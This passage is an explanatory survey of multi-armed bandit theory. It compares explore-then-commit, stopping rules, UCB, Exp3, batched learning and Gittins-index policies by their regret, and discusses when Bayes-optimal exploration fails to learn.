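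The difference between T^(2/3) and the best possible order, √T, grows with the length of the run. At 10,000 steps, T^(2/3) is 464 and √T is 100, and at a million steps they are 10,000 and 1,000. Garivier and colleagues call phases of fixed length "hopeless" when the gap is unknown, because no choice of m gives logarithmic regret for every gap. That is fair if the agent needs logarithmic regret, but the average loss per step still shrinks towards zero, at a rate of T^(−1/3).

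The exploration phase takes up more of the run when there are more actions. *Introduction to the Analysis of Probabilistic Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025) recommends trying each action (T/K)^(2/3) · (ln T)^(1/3) times, which gives regret of order (KT² ln T)^(1/3) with high probability. For ten buttons and 10,000 steps, that is about 210 presses of each button, so the agent spends over a fifth of its steps exploring.

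In some other problems, T^(2/3) is the best rate that any policy can achieve. *Online Learning of Optimal Sequential Testing Policies* (2025) studies an agent that must learn which costly tests to run, and in what order, over many episodes. In this problem, the regret of explore-then-commit grows with the number of episodes at the same rate as the lower bound, up to logarithmic factors. Separating exploration from commitment therefore doesn't always lead to a poor rate, as it does in a bandit.

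### When the agent doesn't know how long it will run

The agent must know T to set an exploration phase of length T^(2/3), but a clinic may run a treatment programme for a year without knowing how many patients will arrive. Kock, Preinerstorfer and Veliyev (2018) proved in *Functional Sequential Treatment Allocation* that when T is unknown, the regret of explore-then-commit grows in proportion to T on some pair of treatments, which is the worst possible rate.

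The theorem is about two treatments with outcomes between fixed limits, and covers every policy that meets three conditions:

- During exploration, each treatment gets on average at least a fixed share of the subjects, whatever the outcome distributions are.
- Afterwards, all remaining subjects get the same treatment, which the policy selects using only the results of the exploration phase.
- The exploration phase never exceeds some fixed number of subjects, however large T is.

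An agent that doesn't know T has to meet the last condition, because it must explore for the same length of time whatever T is. So does an agent that knows T but has a limited budget for experiments. The class is otherwise broad. The agent may allocate treatments at random or in rotation, or adapt the allocation to early results, as long as neither treatment's share becomes too small. It may commit to the treatment with the better average, or keep the old treatment unless a statistical test favours the new one. Kock and colleagues also allow the agent to judge treatments by criteria other than the average outcome, such as a welfare measure that accounts for inequality.

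Like the proofs of the lower bounds for the initial phase, this proof compares two situations that differ only in one treatment, which is the worse one in the first situation and the better one in the second. With limited evidence, the chance of committing to the wrong treatment stays above a positive number in at least one of them, and that mistake adds to the agent's expected loss at every later step. If the length of the exploration phase may depend on T, the same argument gives a lower bound of order T^(2/3). Kock and colleagues show that exploring on about K · T^(2/3) subjects achieves this rate.

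Regret that grows linearly can still grow slowly. In the example with normal rewards, an agent that always tries each action 2,000 times before committing loses at most about 0.0054 per step to wrong commitments. The loss is largest when the gap is about 0.024. Over a million steps it adds up to about 5,400, which is less than T^(2/3), or 10,000. The linear rate becomes a serious problem only when the run is very long compared with the exploration phase.

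The theorem doesn't apply to an agent that never commits permanently. In the doubling trick, the agent plans for 1,000 steps, and if it is still running after that, it discards everything it has learned and starts again. It restarts at steps 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 8,000 and so on, each time choosing m to suit the length of the next stage. A wrong commitment therefore lasts at most until the next restart.

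Besson and Kaufmann (2018), in *What Doubling Tricks Can and Can't Do for Multi-Armed Bandits*, worked out how much this method increases the regret bound. If the regret in a stage of length L is at most a constant times L^(2/3), then the bound for each stage is about 0.63 times the bound for the next, which is twice as long. The bounds for all the stages add up to at most 1/(1 − 0.63), or about 2.7, times the bound for the latest stage, which is no longer than T. The agent therefore keeps the T^(2/3) rate without knowing T, but its regret bound is larger by a constant factor.

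If the agent doubles the planned length at each restart, its total regret is no longer logarithmic. An agent that knows the gap has regret of order ln L in a stage of length L, but a run of T steps contains about log₂ T stages, so the total grows like (ln T)². Besson and Kaufmann show that the agent can keep regret logarithmic by making the stages grow much faster, for example by squaring the planned length at each restart, so that the early stages contribute little to the total.

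Restarting also discards evidence that is still good. The agent can keep it by spreading its exploration over the whole run, which Robbins proposed in 1952. In a modern version called ε-greedy, the agent takes a random action with a small probability at each step and otherwise takes the action with the best average so far. *Exploration and Persuasion* (2024) gives T^(2/3) regret, up to logarithmic factors, when the probability at step t is t^(−1/3). The agent then explores at one step in ten around step 1,000 and one in a hundred around step 1,000,000. If the probability stays constant, regret grows linearly, because the agent keeps taking random actions at the same rate.

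### Why explore at random

The agent doesn't have to explore at random for these calculations to hold. An agent with ten buttons can try them all in 10 presses by pressing them in order. If it picks a button at random each time, it needs about 29 presses on average. The first press always tries a new button. After that, each press has a 9/10 chance of finding a second one, which takes 10/9 presses on average, and so on until the last button, which takes 10. The total is 10/10 + 10/9 + … + 10/1, or about 29.3.

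Choosing buttons at random instead of in rotation makes less difference in a long phase. If the agent divides 566 presses between two buttons at random, a typical split is 271 to 295 instead of 283 each, which makes the comparison only about 0.2% less precise. In an ordinary bandit the order of the presses doesn't affect the payouts, so rotation is slightly better.

Rotation can fail if the payouts follow a pattern in time. Suppose button 1 pays a coin on every odd step but no even step, and button 2 pays a coin on every odd step and every second even step. An agent that alternates between them, starting with button 1, sees button 1 pay every time and button 2 pay half the time. It commits to button 1, which pays on half of all steps, while button 2 pays on three quarters of them. An agent that picks at random tries each button on both odd and even steps, so its averages approach the true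 rates of 0.5 and 0.75.

The adversarial bandit takes this to the extreme. An opponent who knows the agent's policy sets the reward of every action at every step in advance, using any values between 0 and 1. Regret is now the difference between the total reward of the best single action under those values and the agent's total reward. Lattimore and Szepesvári give an example with one round and two actions. If the agent announces that it will take action 1, the opponent gives action 1 a reward of 0 and action 2 a reward of 1, so the regret is 1. If the agent announces that it will toss a fair coin, the opponent's best choice is still to give one action a reward of 1 and the other 0, but the expected regret is only 1/2.

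The opponent can keep any deterministic policy at zero reward over many rounds. It predicts the agent's first action, then gives that action a reward of 0 and every other action a reward of 1. The agent's next action depends only on what it has seen, so the opponent can predict that too and do the same at every step. Over T steps, the rewards of all K actions add up to T(K − 1), so always choosing the best single action would have given a total reward of at least T(1 − 1/K). With ten actions, the agent's regret is therefore at least 90% of the number of steps.

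This result covers explore-then-commit with rotation and the usual forms of UCB, which contain no randomness. Exploring at random before committing doesn't solve the problem either. The opponent can make button 1 the only one that gives a reward during exploration, then switch the reward to button 2. The agent will almost certainly commit to button 1 and get no reward from then on. Against an opponent like this, the agent has to keep choosing at random throughout the run.

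An algorithm called Exp3 does so while still favouring actions that seem to bring high rewards. It estimates the total reward each action would have brought and makes actions with higher estimates exponentially more likely. The agent sees only the reward of the action it takes, so it has to correct for the rewards it misses. If it takes an action with probability 0.1, it multiplies the shortfall from the maximum reward by ten, because it would have missed that action's reward nine times in ten. This makes the estimates correct on average, whatever rewards the opponent wrote down. Lattimore and Szepesvári prove that the expected regret is at most √(2TK ln K) when the agent knows T. For ten buttons and 10,000 steps this is about 680, against at least 9,000 for a deterministic policy facing its worst opponent.

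The guarantee applies to regret averaged over the agent's random choices, and regret in a single run can be much higher. Lattimore and Szepesvári describe payouts for which, in long enough runs, Exp3's regret is at least T/4 with probability greater than 1 in 131. The average can stay low because in other runs the agent earns more than any single action would have, which makes its regret negative.

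## Letting the evidence decide when to commit

An agent choosing between two actions with a fixed exploration phase keeps exploring even when one action is already far ahead, and commits on schedule even when the two are still level. It can avoid both mistakes with a stopping rule. It tries the actions in turn, checks the results as it goes, and commits once the difference between the actions' results passes a threshold. Garivier and colleagues, whose formula gives the best length for a fixed exploration phase, also worked out how much reward such rules save and how they compare with policies that never commit.

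### A threshold for a known gap

Suppose again that rewards are normally distributed with variance 1, and that the agent knows the gap Δ but not which action is better. It then has only two hypotheses to compare. If it starts from even odds, the log odds in favour of the leading action are Δ times that action's lead in total reward. In 1945 Abraham Wald proposed sampling until such odds reach a chosen level, a procedure called the sequential probability ratio test. Garivier and colleagues set the level at TΔ² to 1, so the agent commits after m tries of each action if

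m · Δ · |difference between the averages| ≥ ln(TΔ²)

This level comes from minimizing the agent's expected loss. Trying both actions once raises the log odds by Δ² on average, so raising them by 1 takes 1/Δ² tries of each action and adds 1/Δ to the loss. Committing to the wrong action loses about TΔ. If the agent stops at odds of x to 1, its expected loss is therefore about ln(x)/Δ from exploring plus TΔ/x from the risk of committing to the wrong action. This total is smallest at x = TΔ².

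With a gap of 0.2 and 10,000 steps, the agent commits when one action's total reward is 30 ahead of the other's, which corresponds to odds of 400 to 1. This takes about 150 tries of each action on average, compared with 283 for the best fixed length, and reduces the regret from 73 to about 35. The agent commits within 80 tries of each action in about one run in six, and needs more than 250 in about one in eight.

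For very long runs, the saving approaches a factor of four. After 283 tries of each action, the average log odds are 283 × 0.04 = 11.3, which corresponds to odds of about 80,000 to 1. An agent with a fixed schedule needs this much evidence on average because it also has to be right in the runs where early results are misleading. One with a stopping rule can explore for longer in those runs.

### A threshold for an unknown gap

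When the agent doesn't know the gap, it can measure the evidence that the two actions differ at all. Garivier and colleagues let it commit as soon as

|difference between the averages| > √(4 ln(T/(2m))/m)

The threshold starts high, because a few noisy rewards can produce a large difference, and falls as the agent collects more of them. In a run of 10,000 steps, it falls to 1 after about 22 tries of each action, to 0.2 after about 286 and to 0.05 after about 1,710. The best fixed exploration lengths for gaps of those sizes are 23, 283 and 1,163, so the rule gives roughly the right amount of exploration in each case, though the agent explores longer than it should when the gap is smallest.

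The rule also improves the worst case. When the gap is unknown, no fixed exploration length can guarantee regret below order T^(2/3), but this rule keeps regret to at most 32√T + 2Δ. Because the constant 32 is so large, this bound falls below the fixed-length guarantee of 0.73 · T^(2/3) only after about seven billion steps. However, it is a proven upper limit, and actual regret can be much lower.

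### Never committing

UCB, the upper-confidence policy, never stops comparing. It gives each action an index, which is the action's average reward plus a bonus for uncertainty, and takes the action with the highest index. In a version that Garivier and colleagues call UCB*, the index of action a is

average reward of a + √((2/Nₐ) · ln(T/Nₐ))

where Nₐ is the number of times the agent has tried the action so far. Suppose that after 50 tries of each action in a run of 10,000 steps, the worse action is ahead by luck. Both bonuses are 0.46, so the agent takes the worse action again. If it kept doing so until it had tried that action 500 times, the bonus would shrink to 0.11, while the neglected action's would still be 0.46. The worse action would need an average 0.35 higher to stay in front. It is unlikely to keep such a lead, so the agent goes back to the better action long before then.

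The neglected action's bonus depends only on how often the agent has tried it, so the agent also stops trying an action that really is worse. With a gap of 0.2, that action's bonus falls to the size of the gap after about 196 tries. Versions for an unknown number of steps use the logarithm of the current step instead, so every bonus grows slowly and the agent eventually retries each action.

An agent that knows the gap Δ between two actions' means can dismiss an action sooner. If the less-tried action were better, its mean would be Δ above the other's, so the agent returns to it only while a mean about that high is still plausible. Garivier and colleagues call this policy Δ-UCB.

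The next table gives the coefficient of ln(T)/Δ in the regret of the best strategy of each kind as T grows. It applies to two actions with normal rewards of variance 1, and to consistent strategies, the kind the Lai–Robbins theorem covers.

| | Fixed length | Adaptive stopping | Never committing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap known | 4 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Gap unknown | none | 4 | 2 |

When the gap is unknown, the 2 in the last column is the Lai–Robbins limit. In both rows, an agent that commits has twice the regret of one that doesn't, even if it chooses when to commit as well as possible.

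### Why commitment doubles the regret

The proof uses the same inequality as the bounds for the initial phase. When two panels call for different actions, an agent needs about ln T of evidence to tell them apart and act differently on each. If an action's mean differs by d between the panels, each try of that action yields d²/2 of evidence.

An agent that never commits takes the better action at almost every step. It therefore collects overwhelming evidence, without giving up reward, against any rival panel that differs in that action. The only rivals left are those where that action is unchanged and the other action is good enough to beat it.

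An agent that commits also takes its chosen action thousands of times, but those results come too late to affect its choice. That choice depends only on evidence from the exploration phase, when the agent tries both actions equally often. The rival can therefore differ in both actions, each by a smaller amount that is harder to detect.

| Agent | Hardest rival to rule out | Evidence for each try of the worse action | Constant |
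|---|---|---|---|
| Gap known, never commits | Worse action raised by 2Δ | 2Δ² | 1/2 |
| Gap known, commits | The two means swapped | Δ² | 1 |
| Gap unknown, never commits | Worse action raised by just over Δ | Δ²/2 | 2 |
| Gap unknown, commits | Both means moved to just past the midpoint | Δ²/4 | 4 |

For the agents that commit, the evidence includes the matching try of the better action. Dividing ln T by the evidence gives the number of tries of the worse action, and multiplying that number by Δ gives the regret. In the last row, the agent needs 4 ln(T)/Δ² tries of the worse action, so its regret is 4 ln(T)/Δ.

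Garivier and colleagues compared the five strategies in a simulation with a gap of 0.2 and 400,000 runs. On long runs, regret grew with the logarithm of T, at rates close to the constants in the table and in the predicted order. On short runs, the stopping rule for an unknown gap did very well. The other strategies, including those that knew the gap, overtook it only when TΔ² was much larger than 10. For this gap, that means runs much longer than 250 steps.

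*Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger* reports a similar result on real data, including movie ratings. At every length tested, policies that are optimal in the long run had regret below the value given by the Lai–Robbins formula.

### Commitment after uneven exploration

The factor of two depends on what counts as exploration. Garivier and colleagues point out that UCB, paired with a stopping rule that never stops, is formally an explore-then-commit strategy with the best possible regret. They don't accept this as a counterexample, because UCB is a poor way to explore if the aim is to find the better action. For two actions with equally noisy normal rewards, the fastest way to find the better one is to try both equally often, which is what their theorem assumes.

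But an agent that wants low regret has no reason to find the better action as fast as possible. Suppose it gives a share s of its exploratory tries to the action that currently leads, and commits when the evidence that the two differ reaches ln T. In long runs, it then tries the worse action about 2 ln(T)/(sΔ²) times. The table gives the resulting regret as a multiple of ln(T)/Δ and the total length of exploration as a multiple of ln(T)/Δ².

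| Share of tries for the leader | Regret | Length of exploration |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.00 | 8 |
| 75% | 2.67 | 10.7 |
| 90% | 2.22 | 22 |
| 99% | 2.02 | 202 |

If an agent splits its tries evenly before committing, the constant in its regret is 4. As the leader's share of the tries approaches 100%, the constant approaches 2, the same as for an agent that never commits. The extra regret therefore comes from combining commitment with an even split. An agent that gives the leader 90% of its tries still commits, but its regret is only 11% above the minimum.

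Qin and Russo (2024), in *Optimizing Adaptive Experiments*, developed a theory of this trade-off for any number of actions, motivated by companies that test several versions of a product and then release just one. Their main example is a variant of Thompson sampling with a parameter that sets how often the agent takes the leading action instead of its strongest challenger. In a simulation with six actions and a population of 100 million, lowering this parameter from near 1 greatly shortened the experiment and hardly changed the total regret. They warn that the theory, which assumes a very large population, doesn't apply if the population is small, experiments are expensive or the actions are almost equally good, since quickly choosing a slightly worse action may then be better.

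The relative penalty also shrinks if there are many equally bad actions. With K − 1 inferior actions that share the same gap, Garivier and colleagues show that an agent can explore efficiently, commit once, and have at most

1 + 1/√(K − 1)

times the minimum regret in the long run. This is 2 for two actions, 1.33 for ten and 1.1 for 101. With ten actions, the agent tries the best one three times as often as each of the others, because every comparison uses its average. The extra regret still grows in absolute terms, roughly with √K. Garivier and colleagues conjecture that the penalty stays close to a factor of two if two actions are far better than the rest, since the problem is then almost the same as with two actions.

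### A second round of testing

An agent can also explore evenly and still reach the best constants if it reconsiders its choice once. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Double Explore-then-Commit*, divide the run into four stages:

1. The agent tries both actions equally often, but only for long enough to make a provisional choice.
2. It takes the chosen action until a checkpoint, which comes very early compared with T.
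3. It tries only the other action, until that action's average is clearly above or below the average recorded for the chosen one.
4. It takes the better of the two for the rest of the run.

A wrong choice in the first stage lasts only until the checkpoint. If the checkpoint comes after about (ln T)² steps, the agent needs evidence of order ln(ln T), rather than ln T, for its provisional choice, so the first stage adds almost nothing to the regret of a very long run. The second stage gives the agent an accurate average for the chosen action, so nearly all the noise in the third stage comes from the other action, and the agent needs half as many tries of it as when both averages are uncertain. Jin and colleagues prove that the constants are 1/2 when the gap is known and 2 when it is unknown, the same as for policies that never commit. The method for an unknown gap also reaches the Lai–Robbins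 limit with more than two actions.

These results also concern very long runs. With a gap of 0.2 and 10,000 steps, the published settings for a known gap require 388 tries of each action in the first stage. Those tries alone add about 78 to the regret, more than the total regret of the best fixed-length strategy.

Jin and colleagues also give a version for when the number of steps is unknown. The agent uses the doubling trick but keeps its earlier results, and at each doubling it tests the action it has used less. Its regret therefore stays logarithmic, with the optimal constant of 2.

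### Learning in batches

UCB needs the result of each step before it can choose the next action. In a clinical trial, outcomes may take months, so doctors treat patients in groups and revise the plan between groups. An agent with a fixed exploration phase needs to check its results only once. Jin and colleagues show that their four-stage method can keep its optimal constant while the average number of checks stays below a fixed limit, however long the run is.

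Keeping regret near √T whatever the gap is takes only a few more batches. After t steps, an agent can detect gaps larger than about 1/√t, so any action still in contention adds at most about that much regret per step. If the next batch ends at step t′, it adds at most about t′/√t to the regret, which stays near √T if t′ = √(tT). Starting with a batch of √T steps, the batches end at T^(1/2), T^(3/4), T^(7/8) and so on. In a run of a million steps, they end at steps 1,000, 31,600, 178,000, 422,000 and 649,000, followed by one last batch. The number of batches grows like ln(ln T), and Perchet and colleagues proved that a smaller order of batches can't keep regret near √T.

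The same order appears in a harder problem, where the best action depends on observed features of each case. *The Adaptivity Barrier in Batched Nonparametric Bandits* (2025) compares an agent that doesn't know how hard the problem is with one that does. If the number of batches is a large enough multiple of ln(ln T), the first agent's regret matches the second's up to logarithmic factors. If the multiple is too small, the first agent's regret exceeds the second's by a factor that grows faster than any power of ln T.

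In these results the agent chooses when each batch ends, but *Adversarially Batched Online Learning* (Qiao and Wu, 2026) studies batches that someone else imposes, such as irregular review dates in a trial. It measures the difficulty of a schedule by α, the largest ratio between the length of a batch and the number of steps before it. If a trial has 500 results and must then treat 5,000 patients before the next review, that batch has a ratio of 10. Up to logarithmic factors, the regret is at most √(αKT), so α = 10 multiplies the usual worst-case bound by about 3.2. If no batch is longer than everything before it, the schedule barely raises that bound. For fixed reward gaps, Qiao and Wu prove a bound that grows as α², and they construct a case where regret must grow at least as fast as α^(3/2).

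The measure can overstate the effect of a long first batch because it counts the batch's full length. In the million-step schedule above, α is 1,000, so the bound is about 32 times higher than without batches, even though that schedule keeps regret near √T. The matching lower bound doesn't cover this case, because it applies only when the hardest batch comes after the agent has gathered substantial evidence.

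An opponent who sets the rewards in advance can exploit batches more easily. Qiao and Wu consider an agent that must repeat one action throughout each batch. Its regret grows with the square root of the sum of the squared batch lengths. Dividing 10,000 steps into 100 equal batches raises the regret bound tenfold, because the agent in effect plays 100 rounds with rewards up to 100 times as large.

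### Low regret and a reliable final choice

In some problems, losses during exploration don't matter. *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits* (Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz, 2008) contrasts a trial for a severe disease with a test of cosmetic creams. Patients in the trial suffer if they get the worse drug, but the cosmetics company cares mainly about how good the cream it ends up selling will be. The paper's measure for the second case is simple regret, the expected difference between the mean reward of the best action and that of the action the agent recommends at the end.

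If the agent tries all actions equally often and recommends the one with the highest average, its simple regret falls exponentially with the number of tries. In the earlier panel, the payout rate is 0.9 for button 7, 0.6 for button 2 and 0.1 for the rest. If the agent presses the buttons in rotation, its expected simple regret is at most 0.05 after 200 presses and at most 0.00004 after 1,000.

An agent that keeps its regret low during exploration can't match this in the long run. Bubeck and colleagues prove that if total regret grows only logarithmically on every panel, simple regret falls no faster than one over some power of the number of presses. The theorem covers three or more buttons with different payout rates below 1, and holds for at least one way of ordering them.

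The proof relies on the chance that the best button pays nothing for a long streak of presses. Suppose this button pays half the time, and compare the real panel with one where it is broken and never pays. On the mostly identical panel with the broken button, an agent with logarithmic regret presses that button only about c · ln n times in n presses, for some constant c. On the real panel, the working button fails to pay in that many presses with probability (1/2)^(c ln n), or about n^(−0.69c), and the agent then can't tell it from a broken one. The worst button may also have paid nothing, in which case the two look identical, and any recommendation the agent makes is wrong for at least one of the two ways of placing them. An agent that presses all K buttons equally often presses the best one n/K times, so the probability of such a streak shrinks exponentially with n.

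An agent that explores more has a larger constant c, and so more regret, but its chance of a wrong recommendation can fall faster. *Does 1/2-Tsallis-INF Also Work Well for Best-Arm Identification?* (Zhan, Han and Zhang, 2026) measures this for a policy whose regret is logarithmic on ordinary bandits and of the best possible order against an opponent. At the policy's best setting, the chance that its estimates favour the wrong action after t steps falls at a rate close to 1/t², and no setting makes it fall faster than that. Like Exp3, the policy scales up the results of actions it rarely takes. By step t, it takes an inferior action with a probability of about 1/t, so it multiplies the result by about t, and a single observation can shift the estimated totals by as much as the true difference between them.

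Bubeck and colleagues found, both in theory and in simulations, that for small and moderate numbers of presses, a low-regret policy may recommend better actions than pressing every button equally often. On the panel above, an agent that presses the buttons in rotation spends 80% of its presses on eight buttons that are plainly poor. An agent using UCB soon rarely presses those and concentrates on buttons 7 and 2, either of which could still be the best.

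If tries cost money or take time instead of losing reward, the agent has to weigh that cost against the risk of a wrong recommendation. *Balancing Performance and Costs in Best Arm Identification* (2025) assigns a fixed cost to each try and sets no budget or required accuracy. Suppose each try costs a thousandth as much as a wrong recommendation, and the agent knows the gap. Under the sequential test, it should try each of two actions about 59 times when the gap is 0.2, and accept a 6% chance of error. When the gap is 0.05, it should try each only about 20 times and accept a 42% chance of error, because further tries would reduce the risk of error too slowly to justify their cost.

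## How long an agent that discounts the future should explore

An agent that pays for each try stops exploring when more evidence would not be worth the price. An agent that values later rewards less has a similar reason to stop, even if it will act forever. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, a coin that arrives t steps from now is worth γᵗ coins today. At γ = 0.9, a coin ten steps away is worth about 0.35 coins today. All steps from now on count together as much as 1/(1 − γ) undiscounted steps, which is 4 at γ = 0.75, 10 at 0.9 and 100 at 0.99. Exploring gives up reward now for the chance of more later, so heavier discounting makes it less attractive. If the agent also has a prior over payout rates, it can calculate exactly when to stop.

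### The price of an untried button

Suppose a button pays a coin with unknown probability, and the agent considers every probability from 0 to 1 equally likely. At each step, the agent can press the button or take a fixed payment. It should try the button if the payment is tiny and take the payment if it is almost a full coin. The payment in between at which the agent is indifferent is the button's Gittins index, named after the statistician John Gittins. *The Gittins Index* (2025) describes this as comparing each uncertain option with an equivalent deterministic one.

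The index is the best ratio of discounted coins to discounted steps that any rule for when to stop pressing can achieve. Take the rule "press until the first failure". Under the uniform prior, the first t presses all pay with probability 1/(t + 1), so the ratio is

(1/2 + γ/3 + γ²/4 + …) / (1 + γ/2 + γ²/3 + …)

At γ = 0.75 this ratio is 1.131/1.848, or 0.612. Under a slightly better rule, the agent keeps pressing after a failure that follows several successes. This raises the ratio to 0.621, which is the index. The index is well above the 0.5 coins that the agent expects from its first press, because the agent can keep pressing the button if it does well and stop if it does badly.

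The next table shows how the index rises with patience. The first row gives values from Gittins's 1979 paper, which *Gittens Index* (2019) reprints, and the other two rows give the standard published values.

| Discount factor | Nothing known | After one failure | After two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.621 | 0.426 | 0.318 |
| 0.9 | 0.703 | 0.500 | 0.380 |
| 0.99 | 0.870 | 0.701 | 0.567 |

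At γ = 0.99, the agent would turn down a sure 0.85 coins per step to try a button it knows nothing about. Even after two failures, when it expects only 0.25 coins from the next press, it would turn down a sure 0.55 coins per step to press the button again.

Gittins proved that on a panel with many buttons, the agent maximises its expected discounted reward by always pressing the button with the highest index. It can calculate each index from that button's results alone, so a problem with K buttons splits into K small ones. The theorem requires a constant discount factor and a prior under which the buttons' results are independent, so it doesn't cover the earlier panel with ten candidates, where a coin from button 3 made every other button look worse.

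The Gittins index resembles UCB's index. *A Note on the Equivalence of Upper Confidence Bounds and Gittins Indices* (Russo, 2019) makes the connection exact for normally distributed payouts. As γ approaches 1, the Gittins index approaches the γ-quantile of the agent's beliefs about the button's mean. At γ = 0.99, the mean has only a 1% chance of exceeding that quantile. The approximation can still be rough at this γ. For the untried button above, whose payouts are not normal, the quantile is 0.99 and the Gittins index is 0.870.

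### Two failures and no third try

Suppose γ is 0.75 and the alternative to the unknown button is a sure 0.40 coins per step. The agent tries the button, because the button's index of 0.621 is more than 0.40. If the first press fails, the index falls to 0.426, which is still more than 0.40, so the agent tries again. If the second press fails too, the index falls to 0.318 and the agent takes the sure payment. It learns nothing about the button by doing so, so it makes the same choice at every later step and never presses the button again.

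This isn't carelessness. After two failures a third press would cost 0.40 − 0.25 = 0.15 coins on average. Even if that press revealed the button's exact payout rate, the agent would expect to gain only

(γ/(1 − γ)) · (0.6⁴/4) = 3 × 0.0324 ≈ 0.097 coins

from the knowledge. Here 0.0324 is the average amount by which the button's rate exceeds 0.40, counting 0 when it doesn't. A real press reveals far less, so stopping is clearly right by the agent's own standards.

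The button may still be the better choice. After two failures, the agent assigns a probability of 0.6³, or about 22%, to a payout rate above 0.40. If the true rate is 0.7, the first two presses both fail 9% of the time, and the agent then loses 0.3 coins at every step for the rest of the run. Its expected regret therefore grows linearly and is at least about 0.027 × T. Even before its first press, the agent can calculate a 7.2% chance that the button is better and that it will abandon it after two tries.

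A more patient agent gives up less easily, but it still stops after enough failures. At γ = 0.9 it also stops after two, since the index, 0.380, is below 0.40. At γ = 0.99 it continues after two failures, but the index falls towards zero as failures accumulate, so a longer run of bad luck would make it stop too.

### Rothschild's result and incomplete learning

*A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing* (Rothschild, 1974) models a seller who doesn't know how demand depends on price, treating each price as an arm of a bandit. A seller who discounts future profits and prices optimally will eventually settle on one price, and there is a positive probability that it is the wrong one.

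When the buttons have independent priors, the agent eventually settles on one. If it kept switching between two buttons forever, it would learn both payout rates with ever greater precision, and their indices would approach the true rates. Unless the rates were equal, one index would eventually stay above the other, and the agent would stop switching. The agent can settle on the wrong button because a finite run of failures can push the best button's index below another's. The agent then stops pressing the best button, so its index can't recover.

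Brezzi and Lai (2000), in *Incomplete Learning from Endogenous Data in Dynamic Allocation*, gave a simple proof of incomplete learning for discounted bandits with any number of actions. It extended Rothschild's result for two actions with binary rewards and Banks and Sundaram's later result for priors over finitely many candidate reward distributions.

A seller who can charge any price in a range may never learn which price is best, even when a small change of price would provide some evidence, as McLennan (1984) showed in *Price dispersion and incomplete learning in the long run*. *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies* (Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi, 2010) gives an example in which the chance of a sale at price p is either 1.4 − 0.9p or 0.8 − 0.3p, and the seller doesn't know which. The best price is about 0.78 in the first case and 1.33 in the second. At a price of 1, both formulas give a 0.5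 chance of a sale, so the seller can't learn which is right by charging that price.

Suppose the seller puts a probability of 2/3 on the second formula and charges whatever maximises expected revenue from the next customer. That price is exactly 1, so the seller learns nothing, keeps the same belief and charges 1 forever, earning 0.50 per customer when 0.54 or 0.53 was possible, depending on which formula is true. McLennan proved that, for some pairs of demand curves, a seller who also considers future revenue can end up at the uninformative price too. For the case of two candidate formulas, Harrison and colleagues modified the short-sighted rule so that the seller avoids the uninformative price. The total expected loss then stays below a fixed limit however many customers arrive.

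With more unknowns, failure to learn can be certain rather than just possible. *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part II* (Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto, 2026) studies an agent that chooses a number from a range, such as an advertising budget, and sees a noisy outcome that depends on it linearly. Once the agent is confident in a belief, the payoff it loses by deviating slightly from the choice that looks best and the value of what it learns by doing so both shrink with the square of the deviation. For any fixed discount factor below one, that value eventually becomes too small to justify the variation in choices the agent needs to learn the slope. Under the paper's regularity conditions, an agent that plans optimally knows in advance that it will never learn the true relationship.

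### Optimal by one's own prior, or good in every environment

Exploring optimally might seem to guarantee that the agent finds the truth in the end. The argument against this has four premises:

1. The agent expects its beliefs to settle. Blume and Easley (1993), in *Rational Expectations and Rational Learning*, derive this from a theorem by Joseph Doob: by the agent's own prior, its beliefs converge with probability 1.
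2. They settle on the truth only if the evidence separates the truth from its rivals. On an ordinary panel, a button supplies evidence about itself only while the agent keeps pressing it.
3. An optimal agent presses a button that looks worse only while it expects the information to be worth the cost. With γ below one, the information has a limited value, and enough failures reduce that value below the cost.
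4. The best button can produce that many failures in a row, unless it pays every time.

A Bayes-optimal agent can therefore be stuck with an inferior button forever, with regret that grows in proportion to T, so Bayes-optimality does not guarantee low regret in every environment. An agent can also have low regret in every environment without being Bayes-optimal, because an agent with logarithmic regret keeps returning to buttons that look poor, and most of those visits would be a waste for an agent that discounts the future.

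Only the third premise depends on discounting. According to *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (2019), Kelly proved in 1981 that the undiscounted version of the Gittins rule leads to complete learning. *Regret Analysis of the Finite-Horizon Gittins Index Strategy for Multi-Armed Bandits* (2015) proves near-optimal regret for a version that plans for a fixed number of steps, when the payouts and the prior are both normally distributed.

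How much the third premise matters in practice depends on the length of a step. A seller who discounts at 5% a year and changes a price once a day has a discount factor of about 0.99986 per step, so they look roughly 7,000 steps ahead and would explore for a long time before giving up. *Patient Learning in Endogenous Environments* (Fudenberg and He, 2026) proves that as γ approaches 1, the average discounted loss per step of an optimal agent shrinks to zero uniformly over all possible environments. The first step of the proof uses explore-then-commit. If the agent tries each action about H^(2/3) times, where H = 1/(1 − γ) is its horizon, its discounted regret is of order H^(2/3), and the optimal agent can't do worse than this under its own beliefs.

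The rest of the proof turns this average over beliefs into a guarantee for each environment, and for that the prior has to be well behaved. Roughly, it must spread its probability smoothly, as a uniform prior does. Fudenberg and He give an example of what can otherwise go wrong. An agent puts a probability of 90% on a single hypothesis, that action A always pays 0.5 and action B always pays 0, and spreads the other 10% over every possible pair of payout distributions. In fact, A always pays 0.5 and B always pays 1. The agent takes A forever, however patient it is. It can always put off trying B until A pays something other than 0.5, which would refute the pessimistic hypothesis. That never happens, and each further payment of 0.5 makes the agent more confident in the hypothesis. (Some priors stop even an agent that considers every computable environment from exploring.)

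The best argument for Bayes-optimality is that no other policy does better by the agent's own beliefs and values. In the two-failure example, the agent would give up 0.15 coins by pressing a third time, for information worth less than 0.10. Requiring a guarantee for every environment makes the agent give up coins to protect against panels it considers almost impossible and losses so far in the future that it hardly cares about them. A Bayes-optimal policy also still exists where an early mistake can be permanent and no policy has low regret in every environment.

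Aiming for low regret is equally defensible when the agent knows nothing about its environment, because it then has little reason to trust any particular prior. The Bayesian agent's calculation is only as reliable as the 90% it started with, and the example with actions A and B shows that experience doesn't always correct a bad prior. A regret bound holds on each panel in the class, whatever the agent believed. It also suits anyone who is affected by the results but doesn't share the agent's prior or discount the future as heavily. *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* includes scenarios in which other designs achieve more successes on average than the Bayes-optimal one.

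Bayes-optimality seems the better standard if the agent has a well-founded prior, but an agent with no model is safer aiming for low regret. The choice matters less for more patient agents.

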